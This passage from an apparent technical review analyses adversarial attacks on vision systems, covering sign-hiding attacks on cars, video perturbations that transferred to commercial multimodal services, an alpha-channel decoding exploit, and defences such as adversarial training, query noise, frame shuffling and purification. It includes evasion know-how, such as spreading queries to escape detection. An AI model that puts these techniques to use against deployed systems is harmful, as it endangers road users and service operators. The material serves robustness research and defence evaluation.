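An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so

P(invent) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

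With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3%, and the chance of making a false one appear is about 97%. Averaged over frames, both attacks would have a 50% success rate.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to outdoor tests of the three attacks on research models. The transfer figures in the next table are averages over six target models, including YOLOv8, DETR and versions of Faster R-CNN.

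| Attack | Frames hidden, surrogate (%) | Estimated system success, surrogate (%) | Frames hidden, transfer (%) | Estimated system success, transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

The estimates for RP2 and FTE are higher on unseen models than on their surrogates, although the attacks hid the sign in fewer frames on the unseen models. On the surrogate, a single stretch of road where the attack works poorly can bring the product close to zero. The transfer average probably includes some models that an attack fooled along most of the approach and others that it hardly affected.

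The formula depends heavily on the assumption that success at each moment is independent. The same printed sign, light and detector affect every moment of an approach, so success at one distance makes success at the next more likely. If the moments always succeeded or failed together, a 50% chance per moment would also be a 50% chance of hiding the sign, with or without memory. None of the 30 tests on cars had a mixture of successes and failures, which fits strong dependence at least as well as independence.

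Memory also does not explain which cars were vulnerable. C1, the only car without it, resisted all six attacks, while C2, the only car fooled, has it. The recognition model, the camera and the rules for accepting a detection probably matter as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might use an older model or tune it to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the systems.

The slow test speed may have made the attacks less successful. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, and less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If the car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so at the lower speed and 4 at the higher one. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time, the formula gives it an overall success rate of 10% at the lower speed and 66% at the higher one. Faster driving also adds motion blur, which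 could help either the attack or the detector, so tests in a parking structure are a poor basis for estimating the success rate on a road.

False signs may be more dangerous than hidden ones for cars with memory. SIB's estimated system-level success rate across unseen research models was 64.2% for making a false sign appear and 12.4% for hiding a real one. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the higher figure is a prediction for commercial systems. They judged success by whether the correct sign appeared on the display in time, and a wrong display doesn't necessarily make a car brake or speed up.

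### Commercial video services

An attacker can send a video file directly to an online service without printing or filming anything, but the service may compress the file, resize it or select only some of its frames before the model receives it. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the perturbations still caused errors after whatever processing those services applied. These small tests show that transfer to a commercial model is possible, but they provide little evidence of how its success varies between services or changes when a provider updates its model.

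A service can also give a wrong answer because it decodes the video incorrectly. Some formats include an alpha channel, which records each pixel's opacity. A video player uses it to blend the pixel's colour with the background, so a pixel with a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 25% appears as 50 on black. Software that ignores the alpha channel passes 200 to the model, which therefore receives a different picture from the one the viewer sees.

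An attack that exploits this mismatch between how the service and the player decode a video needs no surrogate model or gradient, and the model may correctly describe the picture it receives. If the attack succeeded on several services, that would show that they share a decoding fault, not that a perturbation transfers between their models. A service could fix the fault by decoding the video as the player does, but not by replacing the model.

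## Tests of defences

Some defences, such as adversarial training, try to remove a model's errors near ordinary inputs. Others, such as random noise, hidden scores and alarms for suspicious queries, mainly make the errors harder to find by querying the model. They do little against an attacker who has already made a perturbation on a surrogate model. Defences that alter the input before it reaches the model, such as shuffling a video's frames, are harder to classify. They may stop every existing perturbation but still leave the model easy to fool for an attacker who accounts for the alteration.

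| Defence | Transfer attacks | Query attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Can make them fail | Can make them fail or take more queries |
| Random noise on each query | Little effect | Hides small differences between answers |
| Detection of similar queries | No effect | Can interrupt the search |
| Hidden scores | No effect | Raises the number of queries |
| Frame shuffling, learned patterns, purification | Can break perturbations made without them | Can do the same, and may make answers noisy |
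| Temporal-consistency checks | Can flag perturbations that vary between frames | Can flag the same perturbations |

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst inputs that an attack can find within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. For each batch of clips, the trainer attacks the current model, then updates the weights so that the model classifies the attacked clips correctly. With a ten-step attack, every update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. A one-step attack needs only two, but the model may learn to resist that step and remain vulnerable to others. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) lists this problem, called catastrophic overfitting, among the limits of adversarial training, along with lower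 accuracy on clean inputs.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VFAT-WS, an adversarial training method for video. It separates each frame's fine detail from its coarse content and moves the detail to a different frame. A stronger version also mixes in detail from other videos. VFAT-WS attacks both versions with a single step and penalises the model for giving them different predictions. This is meant to make the model rely less on fine detail, where adversarial perturbations tend to concentrate.

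They trained with ε = 8. The table gives accuracy in per cent on UCF-101, with AutoAttack at ε = 16.

| Model and training | Clean | AutoAttack | Temporal translation | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, standard | 51.1 | 0.8 | 5.6 | not reported |
| 3D ResNet-18, iterative adversarial | 42.5 | 24.5 | 33.7 | 102 |
| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 44.5 | 31.3 | 40.3 | 40 |
| Video Swin, standard | 59.9 | 2.0 | 10.1 | not reported |
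| Video Swin, iterative adversarial | 40.2 | 22.1 | 38.6 | 372 |
| Video Swin, VFAT-WS | 61.7 | 37.3 | 41.3 | 115 |

Adversarial training helped considerably against both attacks. On 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS kept about 70% of the clean accuracy under AutoAttack, while standard training kept less than 2%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 910 videos, which would give a margin of error of about ±3 points, far smaller than these gains. VFAT-WS also improved Video Swin's clean accuracy, probably because moving and mixing detail gave the model more varied training data. A model trained on the same variations without attacks would be a fairer baseline.

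Wang and colleagues don't say which surrogate they used for temporal translation. The attack removed 89% of the standard 3D ResNet-18's accuracy, whereas its average transfer success on UCF-101 in the original study was 48.6%. The surrogate may therefore have been the target itself or a closely related model. If so, the test was harder than an ordinary transfer test, and the results don't show how well the defence works against attacks made with an unrelated surrogate.

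Some of the other results are suspect. On HMDB-51, the 3D ResNet-18 with iterative adversarial training classified 15.7% of clean videos correctly but 26.4% of those altered by the temporal translation attack. An attack designed to cause errors shouldn't improve accuracy that much, so the two tests probably used different conditions.

The abstract claims that VFAT-WS speeds up training by nearly 490%, but this is relative to OUD, a slower defence. VFAT-WS took 31% to 39% as long as iterative adversarial training. No time is given for standard training, so these figures don't show how much training time the defence adds. The standard models were also fairly inaccurate, and preserving a more accurate model's performance may require more data. For image classifiers, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that good clean accuracy often requires millions of additional training samples.

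Adversarial training for a detector follows the same formula, but J combines several losses. If raising a pixel's value increases the class loss and lowers the position loss, an attack on the class loss would raise it and an attack on the position loss would lower it. Training against only one of these attacks may leave the detector vulnerable to the other. *LipSSD* (2026) instead limits a one-stage detector's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much its output can change when the input changes by a given amount. It is an open question how far the video results apply to detectors in clean mAP, resistance to transferred perturbations and training compute.

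*Defense That Attacks* (2025) adversarially trained 36 image models, both convolutional networks and transformers, and argues that such models give attackers better surrogates. Developers who train models this way may therefore protect their own systems while making attacks on other systems easier.

### Random noise against query attacks

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input. An attacker who estimates a gradient compares two nearly identical inputs, so even weak noise can hide the difference between the answers. With noise of size ν, the finite difference used by NES becomes

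L(x + σu + νv₁) − L(x − σu + νv₂) ≈ 2σ(g · u) + ν g · (v₁ − v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the defender's random directions. The attacker wants the first term, and the second is noise.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the gradient has length 2, σ is 0.001 and ν is 0.02. The attacker's change typically makes a difference of 2 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.004 to the loss, while the defender's noise makes a difference of typically √2 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.057, about 14 times as much. A single pair of queries therefore gives the attacker almost no information about the direction u.

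The attacker can repeat the pair of queries and average the results. Because the noise changes with each repeat, averaging M pairs divides it by √M and leaves the wanted difference intact. In this example, 200 pairs reduce the noise to the size of that difference, so the attacker needs 400 queries instead of two. In general, the number of pairs needed is about (ν/σ)²/2.

Using a larger test change σ takes fewer queries. If σ equals ν, the typical signal in the example is 0.08, which exceeds the noise. With σ and ν both at 0.01, NES almost never failed in Qin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. But the straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as σ grows. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

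Averaging repeated queries helps some attacks more than others. NES already averages over many directions, and in the straight-line approximation it gains more from trying a new direction than from repeating an old one. Random search has to accept or reject each change, so repeating a comparison can prevent a wrong decision. If a square lowers the loss by 0.05 and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.057, the attacker would wrongly reject the square about 19% of the time after one comparison and about 0.3% of the time after averaging ten.

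The experiments fit this account. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries, repeating each measurement ten times raised Square Attack's success rate from 64.7% to 82.9% but lowered NES's from 23.8% to 21.9%. With a limit of 100,000 queries, NES with ten repeats reached 30.9%.

Qin and colleagues also compared noise with adversarial training on a ResNet-50 image classifier, with ε = 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. They tuned the test size and the number of repeats for each attack, so the attacker knew about the noise. The success rates below are calculated from their failure rates.

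| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | NES success (%) | Square Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2 | 57.9 | 85.4 |
| Adversarial training | 61.6 | 27.6 | 84.1 |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2 | 13.6 | 61.4 |

Noise alone lowers accuracy only slightly but protects poorly against Square Attack. At this budget, a new square can change a pixel value by 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, five times the typical noise at ν = 0.02, so the noise usually can't hide the square's effect on the loss. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. It did only slightly better than noise with fine-tuning against Square Attack, but much better against NES.

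These results are for images. Noise should especially hinder V-BAD's targeted attacks on video, which used test changes of size 0.000001. By the formula above, an attacker facing noise of 0.02 would need about 200 million pairs to measure one direction, and so would have to use much larger test changes.

Qin and colleagues didn't test transfer attacks. Random noise should do little on its own to stop them, because a transferred perturbation doesn't depend on measuring small differences and the noise's effect on the loss mostly cancels out.

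### Detecting similar queries

A query attacker sends many slightly different versions of the same input, so an operator can store past queries, or compact fingerprints of them, and raise an alarm when a new query resembles too many earlier ones. Qin and colleagues describe two earlier defences of this kind and argue that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, so that the operator has to keep a longer history and compare each new query with more old ones. They don't test this.

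As with averaging, getting around the defence makes the attack harder to carry out. V-BAD needed an average of 84,294 queries in its hardest targeted test. If the attacker sends one query a minute to avoid notice, the attack takes more than 58 days. A service that receives a million queries a day would have to store about 58 million over that period. An attacker with several accounts could finish sooner if the operator checks each account separately.

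False alarms are another problem, since ordinary users may upload several edited versions of one clip. An object detector connected to a camera receives nearly identical successive frames even without an attack, so similarity alone is a poor warning sign. Detection can also miss attacks that need few queries, such as the ten-query attack by Gupta and colleagues.

### Shuffling the frames

Many video models can recognise an action without seeing its frames in order. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that four models had all classified correctly, and replaced all the frames of each clip with copies of a single frame. The models still classified 62% to 69% of the clips correctly. Adversarial perturbations were more sensitive to frame order, and Hwang and colleagues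 based a defence on this difference.

For each position in the clip, the defence picks a random starting point up to h₁ frames away and copies h₂ consecutive frames from there. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, for example, frames 14 to 16 of the original may become frames 10 to 12 of the new clip. The defence makes ten shuffled clips and combines the model's predictions for them.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. I-FGSM used ε = 4 and did not account for the defence. The informed attack averaged its gradients over random shuffles, much as physical attacks average over simulated views. The models ir-CSN and X3D are efficient 3D convolutional networks.

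| Model | Clean, shuffled | I-FGSM, no defence | I-FGSM, shuffled | Informed attack, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7 | 0.3 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 95.9 | 2.3 | 89.1 | 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 88.1 | 8.3 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| X3D | 90.8 | 1.8 | 37.6 | 52.2 |

The informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one on all four models. An attacker who knows of the defence can always ignore that knowledge and use I-FGSM, so a well-designed informed attack should do at least as much damage. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible frame orders for the attack to cover. That may be true of this attack, but the result doesn't rule out a better one.

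A simple alternative is to add the same pattern to every frame, which shuffling can't disrupt. Hwang and colleagues found that such patterns fooled the models on 72% to 92% of clips at ε = 4, but they didn't test them against shuffling. FeatureFool, the attack by Tang and colleagues, uses such a pattern, and shuffling lowered its success rates only from 70–74% to 62–66%. Each test used 100 videos, so part of that drop could be due to chance.

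Shuffling does even worse in the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues. The figures below are accuracy in per cent after white-box attacks at ε = 8, averaged over their models.

| Defence | I-FGSM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Frame shuffling | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Median of neighbouring frames | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| Rotation | 14.0 | 22.5 |

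Shuffling made almost no difference here, and taking the median of neighbouring frames did more harm than good. Rotation was the best of these defences, but the accuracy and success rates together imply that it lowered clean accuracy from about 74% to 69%.

The larger budget may explain part of the conflict with the original study, but the attacker's knowledge probably matters more. Plinskiy and colleagues say they run attacks through a defence whenever they can compute or approximate its gradient, which is easy for a change of frame order. They don't mark which rows of the published comparison use such attacks. If the attacker also had the exact random order used in the final test, the result would understate how well shuffling works.

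#### Why old perturbations are a weak test

An attacker who ignores a defence computes the perturbation on the undefended model, and the tester then applies it to the defended model. This is a transfer experiment with the undefended model as the surrogate. A perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate may fail after almost any change, as RAP perturbations did when Chow and colleagues resized the images. The tester learns something about that perturbation from the failure, but little about how many others would work.

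Such a test still helps estimate the risk from a transfer attacker who doesn't know of the defence. An informed transfer attacker can add the same defence to the surrogate and average the gradients over its random choices. Random resizing already does this for changes in size, and temporal translation for shifts in time. Both improved transfer, so attackers may be able to make more robust perturbations by copying a defence that randomly changes the input.

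### Learned patterns, consistency checks and purification

A learned defence pattern is a perturbation that the defender trains to push altered videos back towards their correct classes, then adds to every input. In Tang and colleagues' test of this defence, FeatureFool, which wasn't designed to counter the pattern, still succeeded on 64% to 68% of videos. An attacker who knew the pattern could add it to the surrogate's input before computing gradients, or subtract it from the video in advance if the perturbation budget allowed.

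Temporal-consistency checks rely on neighbouring frames normally looking alike and leading to similar predictions. A perturbation computed separately for each frame can break this pattern. Wang and colleagues review two such defences and note that the defences' developers tested them only in a black-box setting. One of the defences, AdvIT, detects altered frames but doesn't recover the correct label. An attacker who knows about the check would make the perturbation consistent across frames. The simplest way is to repeat one pattern in every frame. The background-mixup attack by Li and colleagues already encourages similar gradients in neighbouring frames, though to improve transfer rather than to avoid detection.

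Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the model processes the input. The usual method adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a generative or denoising network to restore a natural picture. *VideoPure* does this with a diffusion model. Plinskiy and colleagues include *VideoPure* in their software, but their published comparison reports no result for it.

Hwang and colleagues tested a simpler version, denoised smoothing, for comparison with shuffling. On I3D, it kept accuracy at 60.1% under ordinary I-FGSM but only 31.1% under an attack designed to defeat it. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 36.4% on SlowFast and from 67.6% to 37.4% on ir-CSN, but was 74.4% under both attacks on X3D. Testing only with ordinary perturbations would therefore have greatly overstated the defence's robustness on three of the four models.

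Purification is harder for detectors. A denoiser that smooths away a distant pedestrian causes the error the attacker wanted, and one that slightly moves an object's edge can lower the IoU of its box. A printed patch is also a real part of the scene, so a network trained to produce natural pictures may preserve it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest defences for small-object detection as a direction for future research. It is not yet established whether purification can preserve small objects while protecting a detector from an attacker who knows about the defence.

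### Keeping the model secret

An operator can withhold a model's weights, architecture or output scores. Withholding the weights doesn't stop transfer attacks, and it gives even less protection if the system contains a public encoder.

Hiding the architecture makes it harder to choose a surrogate. But in the 3,540-pair study of deepfake detectors, a matching backbone helped but was not essential. In Nazeri and colleagues' tests, attacks made on DETR also did considerable damage to Faster R-CNN. Tang and colleagues found that FeatureFool succeeded on 70% to 74% of videos when the pattern came from the target's architecture, and on 64% to 68% when it came from the other network tested.

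Hiding a model's scores limits an attacker who queries it to label-only attacks, which usually take more queries. A detector in use must still reveal some of its output, if only through a display, an alarm or the movement of a car.

Other parts of the system, such as an infrared camera or a car's memory of signs, can provide protection that does not depend on secrecy, but they have their own weaknesses.

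Secrecy about the defence is the least reliable kind of secrecy, because the attacker can test likely defences on a surrogate, and anyone can buy or rent a commercial product. However, the operator can keep the random choices a defence makes for each input unpredictable even after publishing the method. A fair test therefore gives the attacker the method and its settings, but not the random numbers the defence will use next.
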